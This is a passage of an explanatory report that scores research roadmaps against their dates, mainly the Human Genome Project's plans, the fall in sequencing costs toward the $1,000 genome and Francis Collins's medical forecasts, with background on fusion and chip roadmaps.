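# The track record of milestone roadmaps in fusion energy, genomics and semiconductors

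## What a dated research plan promises and how to score it

A research roadmap is a published plan that sets dates for intermediate results of a research programme. Each of these results is a milestone, and a proper milestone has both a date and a test of whether anyone has reached it. Unlike schedules for building bridges or software, a research roadmap gives dates for things its writers do not yet know how to do. Three fields have published many such plans. In 1990 geneticists set out to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA. The chip industry has planned since the late 1980s how to keep shrinking transistors. Fusion researchers have been trying since the 1950s to get more energy out of fusing atomic nuclei than they put in, and then to build a power station around the reaction.

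The genome project finished early, chipmakers kept roughly to their roadmaps for about two decades, and fusion power has missed every date anyone set for it. People remember these programmes because of those outcomes. A programme that ran 30 percent late and produced something fairly useful does not become famous. The well-known cases therefore come mostly from the two ends of the range, and they cannot show how often research programmes keep to their dated plans. They can also mislead about causes, because a forgotten failure may have shared any feature that set the genome project apart from fusion.

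A second filter works before any outcome is known. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, a history of chip planning from inside the industry's research consortium SEMATECH, mention that scientists in basic research think their work too unpredictable for a roadmap. A field where most people think so publishes no dates, so it has no missed dates to count. The eight plans from three fields are also not eight independent trials, because the fusion plans share most of their physics and some of their funders. A handful of cases can still refute a sweeping claim, since one research programme that met its dates shows that it can happen. They can also show the steps by which a particular schedule was met or missed.

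### The basics of the three fields

A DNA molecule has two strands, each a row of units called bases. There are four bases, A, T, G and C. A always pairs with T, and G with C, so each strand determines the other, and geneticists measure length in base pairs. Sequencing means working out the order of the bases. According to *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the NIH and Department of Energy's first five-year plan for the American project, the longest continuous piece of human DNA sequenced by 1988 was 67,000 bases long, about one part in 45,000 of the whole. A working draft of a sequence has many gaps and errors, while a finished sequence meets a fixed standard of accuracy and completeness.

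A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon carrying a great many of them. Factories make chips in batches on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that they then cut up. The two numbers in a chip roadmap that matter most here are the feature size, which is the smallest dimension the process can reliably make, and the diameter of the wafer. Halving the feature size fits about four times as many transistors into the same area, and a wider wafer yields more chips per pass through the factory. In the industry's 1992 roadmap, which Spencer and Seidel reproduce, feature size falls from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.10 in 2007, with a new value every three years. Each generation of manufacturing is called a technology node, and engineers once named nodes after a physical dimension on the chip.

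The easiest fusion reaction joins two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, at around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and no solid wall can hold it. The most developed way to confine it is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields keep the plasma off the walls. The main alternative is to crush a small pellet of fuel, usually with lasers, so fast that it burns before it flies apart.

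The standard measure of success is the scientific gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel to heat it or, with lasers, the energy delivered to the target. Q above 1 is scientific breakeven. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) retraces how the British physicist J. D. Lawson worked out in 1955 what Q depends on. Each deuterium–tritium reaction releases a helium nucleus with 3.5 million electronvolts of energy and a neutron with 14.1 million. The neutron has no charge and escapes, so only the helium, with a fifth of the energy, can reheat the plasma. Below about 50 million degrees, the plasma radiates away more energy than the helium returns, whatever its density. Above that threshold, gain depends on the temperature and on the product of the density and the energy confinement time, which measures how slowly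 the plasma loses its heat.

Multiplying all three gives the triple product:

triple product = density × temperature × energy confinement time

Physicists like the triple product because it is a single number that they can plot against the year. But a milestone stated as a triple product is a weaker promise than one stated as Q, because the same triple product can give different values of Q. Density and confinement time can substitute for each other, but temperature can't substitute for either. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) give an example in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. The American machine TFTR set the tokamak record for triple product in 1996, thanks to exceptionally hot fuel, but the tokamak record for Q came from a 1997 shot at the European machine JET that did not set a triple-product record.

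Q overstates a machine's performance because it leaves out the electricity that the lasers or heaters waste. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant needs a Q of about 20 or more with magnets and about 100 or more with lasers. On December 5, 2022, a shot at the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, reached 1.5, making it the first experiment of any kind to pass 1. The laboratory reached 4.13 in April 2025. JET's long-pulse shots of 2021 and 2023, which were not attempts at a record, reached 0.33 and 0.37.

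### Kinds of milestone and kinds of plan

Some milestones can be checked by counting. The 1990 genome plan, for example, called for 10 million base pairs of human DNA, in long continuous stretches, within five years. Other milestones set a level of performance, such as sequencing at 50 cents per base pair or a Q above 1, which somebody has to measure under agreed conditions.

A milestone can also be a machine. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) largely sets out a sequence of machines, from test reactors up to a demonstration reactor, which would show that fusion can produce electricity before commercial stations are built. It is easy to check whether a machine has been built, but this does not show how well it will perform, so a programme can meet its construction milestones for years without learning much about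 its goal.

The milestones hardest to set dates for are practical uses, such as commercial power stations in the fusion plan and treatments for genetic diseases in the genome plan, which set no date for the treatments. These depend on utilities, doctors, regulators and customers whom the programme does not control. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as only one of three equally important axes of progress toward commercial fusion, alongside economics and social acceptance. They observe that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower demonstrated performance than the tokamak or the laser, in the hope that those designs will do better on economics and social acceptance.

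Plans also differ in whether they are forecasts or commitments. A forecast states what the planners expect to happen, so nobody has broken a promise if it fails. In their 1994 roadmap, the chip industry's planners assumed that complexity would keep quadrupling every three years for another fifteen years. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on a rule for the slowdown, so the planners kept the trend. A commitment makes someone answerable for the date, as when the genome project's backers told Congress that the work would cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005.

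A conditional schedule holds only if stated conditions, usually funding, are met. The 1976 fusion plan is the clearest example. It set out five funding paths, each with a different prospect, from a demonstration reactor around 1990 to possibly no practical fusion power. Its reference path led to a reactor in 1998.

Real documents mix these types. The chip roadmap began as something close to a forecast, but companies then based their development plans on it and SEMATECH organised its programmes around it, which presumably helped make it come true. The 1990 genome plan was a commitment with conditions. It assumed that funding would quickly reach $200 million a year, and it ruled out sequencing anything as large as a whole chromosome until the cost had fallen to the target.

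### Rules for keeping score

Managers of large projects measure progress against a baseline, the officially approved schedule and cost at a given time. When a baseline stops being believable, they replace it, which is called re-baselining. They then usually count delay from the new dates, so a project can be ten years late and still officially on schedule. Measuring from the first published date avoids this problem. The choice of date matters even when nobody is hiding anything. In 1991 a government and industry workshop set out a path to chips with 0.12-micrometre features by 2000. A year later, the industry's own roadmap gave 2004 for the same feature size. A factory that achieved it in 2002 would have been two years late against the workshop's date but two years early against the roadmap's.

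A plan's definition of success can change even when its date does not, so a scorer has to record both. In 1990 the genome planners' goals included the complete sequence of human DNA. By the end of the project, according to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*, the target was 95 percent of the gene-containing part of the sequence, at 99.99 percent accuracy. This target was more precise than the original goal but covered less of the genome.

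Some milestones have not been reached. Leaving them out would make the worst plans look better than they were, so the time elapsed so far counts as a lower bound. The 1976 fusion plan allowed about 22 years for a demonstration reactor on its reference path. By December 2026, more than 50 years had passed without one, so the wait was at least 2.3 times as long as planned and still growing.

That figure means little until one knows whether the funding on which the 1998 date depended ever came. If it did not, the planners' estimate was never tested. But a planner who makes a date conditional on a budget that no legislature would grant can never be wrong, so it is sensible to record both the delay and whether the conditions were met, without letting either cancel the other. The Department of Energy noted in 1993 that appropriations for the genome project had never reached the level the planners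 assumed, with about $170 million for fiscal 1994, and the project still finished early.

### The slip ratio, with one example worked through

The slip ratio measures lateness as the time taken to reach a milestone divided by the time planned when the milestone was first announced. A ratio below 1 means the milestone was reached early, and a ratio above 1 means it was reached late.

The NIH and Department of Energy began their genome plan on October 1, 1990, and expected it to take about 15 years. The project's leaders announced its completion on April 14, 2003, in *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), published by the NIH's genome institute, the NHGRI. The project took 12.5 years, or about 0.83 of the planned time.

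By the standard of the day, a finished sequence had fewer than one error in 10,000 letters and no gaps except where the technology of the time could not reliably read the DNA. Regions that were too hard to read therefore did not count against completion. According to the NHGRI's later fact sheet, *Human Genome Project*, the 2003 sequence covered 92 percent of the genome, with fewer than 400 gaps. A new consortium announced the missing 8 percent on March 31, 2022, and described it in *The complete sequence of a human genome*. That sequence still left out the Y chromosome, which followed in August 2023, as Genome Informatics' *A complete Y chromosome* (2023) records.

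The starting point is also open to argument. The 15-year figure comes from the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), which outlined three five-year periods without fixing a start date. In October 1998, the agencies revised the schedule with *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1998), which set an earlier finish date of the end of 2003.

| Clock starts | Years planned | Test of "complete" | Test met | Years taken | Slip ratio |
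| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1990 | 15 | Finished sequence, 2003 standard | April 2003 | 12.5 | 0.83 |
| October 1990 | 15 | No gaps, all chromosomes except Y | March 2022 | 31.5 | 2.1 |
| October 1990 | 15 | No gaps, all chromosomes | August 2023 | 32.9 | 2.2 |
| April 1988 | 15 | Finished sequence, 2003 standard | April 2003 | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| October 1998 | 5.2 | Finished sequence, 2003 standard | April 2003 | 4.5 | 0.86 |

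By these scores, the same project finished early, on time or after more than twice the planned time. The 0.83 is probably the fairest single figure. The 1990 plan is a better baseline than the 1988 report because it was the first with a start date and a budget, and the gaps held little of what most users wanted. The 2022 team added nearly 200 million base pairs but found only 99 likely protein-coding genes in them, in a genome with some 20,000. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the 1988 committee, also recalled that its members had not been sure even 99.9 percent accuracy was possible, so the project was more accurate than its planners had hoped. Still, anyone who reads "complete sequence" literally has a good case for 2.2.

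The same delay raises the ratio more on a short plan than on a long one. A one-year delay gives 1.5 on a two-year plan and 1.07 on a fifteen-year plan, so reporting the delay in years as well is useful.

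## The Human Genome Project, 1990 to 2003

### Where the 15 years and $3 billion came from

In a 1988 report, a National Research Council committee estimated that a skilled worker could sequence at most 100,000 bases a year, at $1 to $2 a base. At that rate, the 3 billion bases of the human genome would take 30,000 person-years and at least $3 billion. People often explain the genome project's budget with this calculation, at a dollar a base, but the committee never proposed to do the work that way. It expected most of the sequencing to wait for cheaper methods, and it also wanted the DNA of mice and simpler organisms sequenced for comparison, which would have doubled the cost.

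In *A Behind-the-Scenes Story of Precision Medicine*, the geneticist Maynard Olson (2017) recalls that he and the other committee members had no idea what sequencing a base would end up costing. In his account, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, chose the project's length and annual budget on political grounds. Watson proposed 15 years because critics would call a ten-year project late before it had properly started, and no institution would back a twenty-year one. A budget above $200 million a year would be an easy target for cuts. A smaller one would leave nothing for states like Illinois, and the project needed support from more than the few states with the biggest laboratories. The 1988 report itemises the $200 million ($120 million for 1,200 people, $55 million for construction and equipment, and $25 million for shared services), but if Olson remembers correctly, the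 committee fitted these items to a total that had already been chosen.

Because the date was chosen this way, the project's early finish shows that Watson left enough time, but is only weak evidence that anyone in 1988 could predict the pace of sequencing. Some able biologists expected the work to take far longer. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, thought it would take 100 years. That would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985, according to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology.

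### Why the maps came first

The committee considered starting large-scale sequencing at once in one or a few big centres, but decided that sequencing was still too slow and expensive. It also decided against leaving the job to ordinary research grants, because the full sequence might then take more than 20 years or never be finished. It recommended starting with maps and pilot projects, then sequencing on a large scale once the methods had improved.

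The project also had reasons other than price to map the genome before sequencing it. Laboratories could read only 250 to 500 bases at a time, while most human genes extend over many thousands. Reading random snippets of the genome would have left short pieces with millions of gaps between them. Human DNA also contains many repeated stretches, so snippets from different places can look the same. A map helps with both problems. To make one, researchers copy long pieces of human DNA inside bacteria or yeast and work out the order of these copies, called clones, along the chromosomes. They can then sequence one clone at a time and know roughly where every snippet belongs. The maps would also be useful before large-scale sequencing began, because a laboratory hunting for a disease gene could ask for the right clone instead of searching for it from scratch.

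The risky part of the plan was waiting for better methods. The committee assumed that in each of three five-year periods, the project could handle work five times as complex as in the period before, for the same money. A dollar in the third period therefore had to buy about 25 times as much as in the first.

### The three plans and their scores

The first two kinds of goal in the five-year plans were maps. A genetic map shows the order of markers, which are recognisable places where people's DNA differs. Researchers build one by studying how families inherit these markers. Chromosomes swap pieces when eggs and sperm form, so markers that lie close together usually pass to a child together, while distant ones often separate. Two markers are one centimorgan apart if they separate in 1 percent of cases, which in human DNA corresponds to about a million bases on average. A map with a marker every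 2 to 5 centimorgans needs 600 to 1,500 markers.

A physical map measures distance in bases. The project used sequence-tagged sites as the map's landmarks. These are short stretches of DNA that occur only once in the genome, and any laboratory that knows their sequence can detect them. Placing one every 100 kilobases (100,000 bases) takes about 30,000 of them.

Sequencing capacity is the number of bases that all the centres together can finish in a year, which planners counted in megabases (millions of bases). Cost per base is the cost of producing each finished base, including preparing the DNA. It is the least reliable of the measures because laboratories used different methods and a more accurate sequence costs more.

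The results below are worldwide, so they include work that the American plans did not fund. For several goals, the records give the status in October 1998 rather than the date researchers reached them, so the ratios for those goals are upper limits.

| Plan | Goal | Due | Result | Slip ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | Genetic map, markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart | September 1995 | 1-centimorgan map, September 1994 | 0.8 |
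| 1990 | Physical map, markers 100 kilobases apart | September 1995 | 52,000 markers by October 1998 | up to 1.6 |
| 1990 | Sequencing at $0.50 a base | September 1995 | About $0.50 in October 1998 | up to 1.6 |
| 1990 | Finished sequence | End of 2005 | April 2003 | 0.83 |
| 1993 | Physical map, same goal | September 1998 | 52,000 markers by October 1998 | about 1.0 |
| 1993 | Capacity of 50 megabases a year | September 1998 | 90 megabases a year by October 1998 | 1.0 or less |
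| 1993 | 80 megabases sequenced, all organisms | September 1998 | 291 megabases by October 1998 | below 1 |
| 1998 | Working draft of 90 percent of the genome | End of 2001 | Announced June 2000, published February 2001 | 0.5 or 0.7 |
| 1998 | 500 megabases a year at $0.25 a base or less | End of 2003 | Over 1,400 megabases a year at under $0.09, November 2002 | 0.8 or less |
| 1998 | Finished sequence | End of 2003 | April 2003 | 0.86 |

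The two goals that lagged are easy to miss in the official record. The Department of Energy's final table of achievements dates the physical map to October 1998 but omits its original due date of 1995, and the table leaves out the 50-cent goal. The physical map is also a small case of re-baselining. In 1993 the planners kept the goal but gave it a new date, so a map that was up to three years late by the original schedule counted as on time.

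Training did worse than either. The NIH and Department of Energy had planned to support about 600 trainees a year by the fifth year, but there were too few places to train that many people across biology, computing and engineering. In 1993 the planners dropped the target without setting another.

The delay in sequencing was the one that endangered the project. Sequencing a base cost $1 to $2 in 1988 and about 50 cents ten years later, a two- to fourfold drop. The 1988 committee had hoped for roughly a 25-fold gain in productivity over that decade. It had also wanted a capacity of 1,000 megabases a year by 2000, but in October 1998 world capacity was 90, and the planners' new target was 500 by the end of 2003. Then the price fell more than fivefold in four years, and capacity rose about sixteenfold. The project was behind on the technology it most needed for most of its duration, but this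 late, rapid improvement allowed it to finish early.

### Why the second plan came two years early

The first plan was supposed to run until September 1995, but Francis Collins, who directed the NIH's genome centre, and David Galas, who had run the Department of Energy's side, replaced it in October 1993. The usual explanation, which NHGRI's *1993* repeats, is that progress had been faster than expected.

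In *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, Collins and Galas expected the genetic map to be finished on time. Geneticists had found a new kind of marker, the microsatellite, a short motif that repeats a different number of times in different people. They could test for it with the polymerase chain reaction, a quick way of copying a chosen stretch of DNA, and this made family studies much faster. Collins and Galas also added a goal of finding genes, which the 1990 plan had only implied.

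They were much less optimistic about sequencing. They thought the cost might fall to 50 cents a base by 1996, which they gave as the original target date, but warned that laboratories would still be sequencing too slowly to cover the whole genome. They estimated that finishing by 2005 would require $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone, starting immediately. That was more than half of what the United States was then spending on the entire project. The early revision was therefore also a request for money, as the project had received $171 million in fiscal 1993 against a projected need of $219 million.

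### From 2005 to 2003

By the autumn of 1998, eight years into the project, the centres had finished about 6 percent of the human sequence. At 90 megabases a year, the rest would have taken about 31 years. The planners still proposed on September 14 to finish by the end of 2003, two years earlier than previously planned.

In May 1998, J. Craig Venter, a geneticist who had worked at the NIH, and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced that they would sequence the human genome in competition with the public project, through a company that became Celera Genomics. Another firm, Incyte, announced its own plan in August. Celera intended to skip the map and use the whole-genome shotgun method, in which a laboratory breaks the entire genome into random fragments, reads them all, and uses a computer to work out how they overlap. The public centres also used a shotgun method, but on one mapped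 clone at a time, so that an assembly mistake would be confined to a small region. The NHGRI warned in its 1998 goals that Celera might have serious trouble putting its fragments in the right order.

The 1998 plan added a new goal, a working draft covering at least 90 percent of the genome by the end of 2001. Sequencing a clone takes two steps. Machines first read random fragments until they have covered most of it, and people then close the gaps and resolve the contradictions. Because the first step was highly automated and the second was slow, the centres could publish a rough version of nearly the whole genome long before they finished. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998) reports that some people disliked the idea, fearing that the draft would waste money if it was later thrown away, or that someone would decide it was good enough and stop there.

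Within six months the schedule moved again, when the project's leaders promised in March 1999 to deliver the draft in the spring of 2000, about 18 months early. The NHGRI and the Wellcome Trust, the British charity that paid for much of the non-American work, declared the pilot phase over, and Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule* records awards of $81.6 million for full-scale sequencing. Celera was then aiming for the end of 2001, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN GENOME*. By September 24 the public database held 821 megabases of human sequence, 429 of them finished.

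On June 26, 2000, the two sides announced their drafts together at the White House. The tie was partly negotiated. Human Genome News' *Human Genome Project Milestones Celebrated at White House* (2000) describes how Ari Patrinos, who headed the Department of Energy's programme, brought the rivals together for a series of meetings at his home, where they agreed on a joint announcement and simultaneous publication. The centres needed almost three more years to turn the public draft into the finished sequence of April 2003.

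### What made it early

The planners had already counted on several of the factors usually cited to explain why the project beat its target dates. Those factors can explain why it did not fail, but not why it was early.

The 1988 committee pointed out that, unlike many physics projects of similar size, this one could be divided among laboratories, which could even work on different sections of the same chromosome. By 1999 the consortium had divided the work. *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (Collins, 1999) describes how 16 centres each took their own regions while a central server tracked every clone to prevent duplicate sequencing. Five of the centres did most of the work.

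Funding rose every year, but in the first half of the project it fell short of what the planners had assumed. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* table shows $223 million for 1995, when the projected need was $260 million. Appropriations did not pass $260 million until 1997. They rose to $304 million in 1998 and $437 million in 2003, so the money was available when the centres could finally use it.

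The fixed quality standard allowed at most one error in 10,000 bases, a limit ten times as strict as the 1988 committee had been willing to accept. This should have slowed the work, but it probably protected the quality of the finished sequence once the race began, because no centre could win by submitting worse work.

Daily data release was a change from the early plans. In 1993 laboratories had six months to share their results, but from 1996 the sequencing centres published each assembled stretch of sequence within 24 hours. Fast release must have prevented some duplicated effort, though nobody seems to have measured how much time it saved. It also let everyone see which centres were keeping up, and gave Celera free use of the public data.

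Older sequencers separated DNA fragments in a slab of gel that a technician had to pour and load. A capillary sequencer runs each sample through its own hair-thin tube, and it loads the samples and refills the tubes automatically. Applied Biosystems developed the model that produced most of the human sequence, and *Notes from a Revolution* argues that the work would have taken many more years without it.

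A rough calculation suggests that this is a little too strong. At the 1998 price of 50 cents a base, the missing 2.8 billion bases would have cost about $1.4 billion. The Americans expected to do 60 to 70 percent of the sequence, so their share was at most about $1 billion over the seven years to 2005, and their budget was already above $300 million a year. They could have afforded to meet the original date at 1998 prices. Capacity was the harder problem, since the centres would have had to sequence more than four times as fast, with far more people pouring gels. Without the new machines, the project would probably have finished around 2005 or somewhat later, instead of in 2003.

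### How much was Celera?

Leaders of the public project said they would have moved the date anyway. Richard Gibbs, who ran the sequencing centre at Baylor College of Medicine, pointed out that Collins had described the project as two years ahead back in 1995. Collins admitted that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect" but said the centres would keep to 2003 even if Celera gave up the next day. Both men had an obvious interest in saying so, but the dates give them some support. HUM-MOLGEN's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) mentions that the planning had taken a year and a half, so it began in early 1997, more than a year before Celera existed. The project had also finished sequencing yeast in April 1996 and the bacterium *E. coli* in September 1997, both ahead of their 1998 deadlines. But none of this shows that the planners had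 settled on 2003 before May 1998.

Robert Waterston, who directed the sequencing centre at Washington University, was more relaxed about it once the draft was out. Russo reports in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* that Waterston gave a talk attributing the acceleration to better machines and to Venter, whom he showed scowling in a large photograph.

American funding rose by 4 percent in fiscal 1999, while the amount of finished human sequence more than doubled. This suggests that fear of Celera did not speed up the American work mainly by increasing its funding. Cheaper sequencing and a shift of money from pilot projects to production must account for most of the increase in output. The pattern was different in Britain, where the Wellcome Trust's genomics spending rose from $61 million in 1998 to $104 million in 1999 and $121 million in 2000, according to a Stanford University survey of funders.

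Celera's influence is clearest in the draft sequence. Neither the 1990 plan nor the 1993 plan included a draft. The 1998 plan, the first after Celera's announcement, added one, and less than a year later the project's leaders moved its deadline forward by 18 months. The finished sequence came only eight months before the date set in the 1998 plan. Better machines alone would have sped up both, but they would not have given the centres a reason to produce a rough version of the whole genome first. A reasonable guess is that Celera brought the draft forward by a year or more and the finished sequence by less.

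No one can separate the two causes completely, because Perkin-Elmer, which owned Applied Biosystems, both backed Celera and sold the new sequencers to the public centres. The race between Celera and the public centres increased sequencer sales.

### The bill

The project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to the NHGRI (2003), or 90 percent of the estimate given to Congress. That figure seems to cover only American spending, since American appropriations from 1991 to 2003 total $3.6 billion before adjusting for inflation. Foreign partners produced roughly a third of the sequence with their own money, and worldwide spending had passed $3 billion by November 2000, so part of the American saving came from work that others paid for. But the American money also paid for genome maps, the genomes of other organisms, new technology and research on ethics. None of these figures is the price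 of sequencing one genome, which fell enormously in later years.

### Did the finish line move?

The planners narrowed the project's goal in the same 1998 document that brought its completion date forward to 2003. The original goal was the complete sequence, but a footnote to the 1998 goals exempted DNA that laboratories could not stably clone and sequence with current technology. According to the footnote, the centromeres, the pinched regions of chromosomes where fibers attach during cell division, and other highly repetitive DNA might not be ready by 2003.

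The objection is fair, and people inside the project raised it first. In 1998, several members of the advisory council worried that, without a more detailed definition, somebody could declare the genome complete in 2003 regardless. "Current technology" is the weakest part of the wording, because a standard tied to it can be lowered to whatever the machines can do. The 1998 goal also didn't include the later target of 95 percent of the gene-containing DNA.

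Still, the planners published the exception more than four years before they used it, and they attached conditions that others could check. The centres had to meet the accuracy limit and record the size and position of every gap they could not close. They sequenced 99 percent of the gene-containing DNA, and the review *Personalised Medicine* puts the error rate at about one in 100,000, a tenth of what the standard allowed.

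More effort in 2003 would not have filled the remaining gaps. In a centromere, a unit of about 171 bases repeats thousands of times with only slight variations. Machines that read several hundred bases at a time produced snippets that fit equally well in thousands of places, and the bacteria used to copy such DNA often lost or rearranged it. The gap-free sequence published in 2022 relied on machines that read about 20,000 bases at a time accurately, and others that read more than 100,000 with more errors. It also relied on an unusual cell line with two identical sets of chromosomes, which removed the risk of mistaking a difference between the mother's and father's copies for a difference between two repeats.

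The 1988 committee had anticipated this problem. It wanted the early pilot projects to determine, among other things, whether some human DNA would be impossible to clone.

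## The $1,000 genome and the promised medical benefits

By the time the public centres finished the human sequence in 2003, Francis Collins had begun predicting what would follow, both for the price of reading one person's genome and for medicine. He had been attaching dates to the medical predictions in lectures and articles since 1999. His institute, the NHGRI, then paid for much of the work in both areas.

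### The grants

Collins wrote in Global Agenda (2003) that sequencing a person's whole genome for $1,000 or less was among NHGRI's most audacious goals for the next decade. The first grants, worth more than $38 million, followed in October 2004. Sequencing 3 billion bases then cost at least $10 million, according to NHGRI (2004). Eleven teams were to develop machines that could do it for about $100,000 within five years. Seven groups started on the $1,000 genome, for which the announcement gave no date. *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, by the programme's director, Schloss, describes a plan to make sequencing a hundred times cheaper in five years and a hundred times cheaper again five years later, which implies target dates of 2009 and 2014.

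One company received $6.1 million to shrink the genome project's capillary sequencing onto a microchip. Most of the other teams aiming for a $100,000 genome worked on sequencing by synthesis, in which an enzyme builds a matching strand along a piece of DNA and a machine detects each base as it is added. The pieces can sit side by side on a surface or on tiny beads, so one machine can read a huge number at once. Several of the groups aiming for a $1,000 genome worked on nanopores, holes about two billionths of a metre wide. They hoped to pull a single DNA molecule through the hole and identify each base from an electrical signal. Another group wanted to thread the DNA through a ring-shaped molecule and measure the friction.

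The winner would have been hard to pick from that list. The machines that came to dominate use sequencing by synthesis, but they descend from a design by Solexa, which was not among the 2004 grantees and later became part of Illumina. 454 Life Sciences received more than any other company, $7 million, but its machines supplied the figures for just one quarter of the institute's cost records. Nanopore sequencing also worked, but it took longer. Two researchers had the idea in 1989 and got their first NHGRI grant in 1995, and Oxford Nanopore Technologies brought out the first commercial machine in 2015, after Illumina had claimed the $1,000 genome.

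The programme gave out about $220 million over ten years. Salisbury, who interviewed Schloss for Techonomy, writes that the institute had invested to some degree in every sequencer on the market. In some cases it had only funded laboratories that tested a new machine early. Companies also had the prospect of a large market to motivate them, so nobody can say how much later the cheap genome would have come without the grants.

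### How the price fell

The NHGRI collected costs from the sequencing centres it funded, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio, who worked with the figures, describe them in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The last column below shows what a genome would have cost if the 2001 price had halved every two years, the pace people usually associate with Moore's law for computer chips.

| Date | Cost per genome | Cost if halved every two years |
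| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | $95 million |
| October 2004 | $18,519,312 | $33 million |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | $12 million |
| October 2009 | $70,333 | $5.8 million |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | $2.9 million |
| January 2015 | $3,970 | $940,000 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | $720,000 |
| February 2019 | $989 | $230,000 |
| August 2021 | $562 | $96,000 |

Wetterstrand and LoTempio's genome costs are listed three entries late from May 2016 onward, so the last two dates come from their table of costs per megabase. The series ends in May 2022, when the cost per megabase was the same as in August 2021.

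The centres passed the first target between July 2009, when a genome cost $108,000, and October 2009. That was almost exactly five years after the first grants, for a slip ratio of about 1.0. Illumina claimed to have reached the second target, the $1,000 genome, in 2014, which would also be on time. But at the institute's own centres, the price stayed between $1,000 and $1,900 for more than three years from 2015, so by that measure the ratio is 1.4. The institute's figure is probably the better test, since a vendor chooses the conditions for its own announcement.

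Nearly all of sequencing's advantage over Moore's law came from one change of method, though people often show the two curves together as if sequencing had beaten it steadily. From 2001 to October 2007, the cost of sequencing fell about 13-fold, when Moore's law would have given 8-fold. Then the centres switched to the new machines, and in four years the cost fell about 920-fold instead of 4-fold. In the next ten years it fell 14-fold, less than half of what Moore's law would have given. The big drop in 2015 came from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which used much the same chemistry as before but ran many instruments in parallel.

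### What the price left out

NHGRI counted labour, chemicals, overheads, the first stage of data processing and part of the cost of the machines. Its *Cost Categories* lists the exclusions, such as quality control, project management, computing equipment and all later analysis. That analysis includes finding where a person's DNA differs from other people's and whether the differences matter, which is what a doctor would want to know.

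The figure was also an estimate for a standard genome, and for years the centres were mostly sequencing other things. They multiplied their average cost per base by 3 billion, then by the number of times a machine must read each base for a reliable result. They assumed 6 readings for the old machines and 30 for Illumina's, which read DNA in much shorter pieces. Real projects could cost more. The dog genome, which is about as large as ours, had cost roughly $30 million by the time it was published in 2005, when the curve showed about $14 million.

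The product also changed. From 2008 the centres assumed that a laboratory would align its snippets with the existing human sequence instead of assembling a genome from scratch. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say that the $1,000 genome is "really the $1000 alignment". An alignment is good enough for most medical uses, but the $95 million cost in 2001 and the $562 cost in 2021 are for somewhat different products.

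### Scoring the medical forecasts

*Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999) presents its forecast through a hypothetical patient named John, who is 23, smokes and has high cholesterol. In 2010 he takes 15 genetic tests, all for illnesses that doctors know how to prevent. He learns that his lifetime risk is 70 percent for coronary artery disease and 40 percent for lung cancer. His doctor prescribes a drug chosen to suit his genes, and he gives up smoking.

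Around 2000 Collins also made six milder predictions for 2010, which he reprinted in Collins (2010), *Has the revolution arrived?* He judged that all six had come true, with caveats, but admitted that the genome project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". Both judgments can hold because a prediction that tests will be "available" can come true whether or not anyone benefits from them.

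The forecasts for 2020 come mainly from Collins, McKusick and Jegalian's *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*. For the twentieth anniversary of the draft sequence, the trade magazine GEN asked specialists to assess several of Collins's predictions. The first six rows below are the 2010 list.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | On sale, but of limited use for common diseases | Met in wording |
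| Ways to reduce risk for several of them | 2010 | Tests and extra screening for breast and colon cancer already existed by 2001 | Met, but easy |
| Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | 2010 | Collins counted it as met; in 2021 doctors still reported discomfort with genetic results | Doubtful |
| Genetic testing of IVF embryos widely available and fiercely debated | 2010 | Collins counted it as met | Met |
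| U.S. ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | Congress passed one for health insurance and jobs in 2008 | Met |
| Unequal access to genetic medicine | 2010 | Still unequal | Met |
| Gene therapy works for a few conditions | 2010 | U.S. approvals for inherited diseases in 2017 and 2019 | 7 to 9 years late |
| Scientists understand the genetic basis of most diseases | 2010 | Known variants explained a small part of inherited risk | Missed |
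| Genetic tests guide the prescribing of many drugs as standard practice | 2020 | Testing before prescription still rare in 2021 | Missed |
| Doctors profile every tumour and match treatment to it | 2020 | Routine for some markers in several cancers | Partly met |
| Genome sequence for under $1,000 | 2030 | 2014 or 2019 | 11 to 16 years early |

The forecast about understanding most diseases comes from a talk reported in Harvard Magazine (2001). The list scores well partly because one item is a law and another predicts a failure. Forecasts that depended on finding the causes of common diseases, or on treating those diseases, usually slipped. GEN says gene therapy succeeded "just a little later" than Collins expected, which understates the delay, since he forecast ten years and it took 17 to 19.

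*A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures* (Wade, 2010) describes a study of whether genetic variants could predict heart disease. Researchers took 101 variants that earlier studies had linked to the disease and checked them in 19,000 women whom doctors had followed for 12 years. The variants had no value for predicting who would fall ill, and asking about family history worked better.

### What stood between a sequence and a treatment

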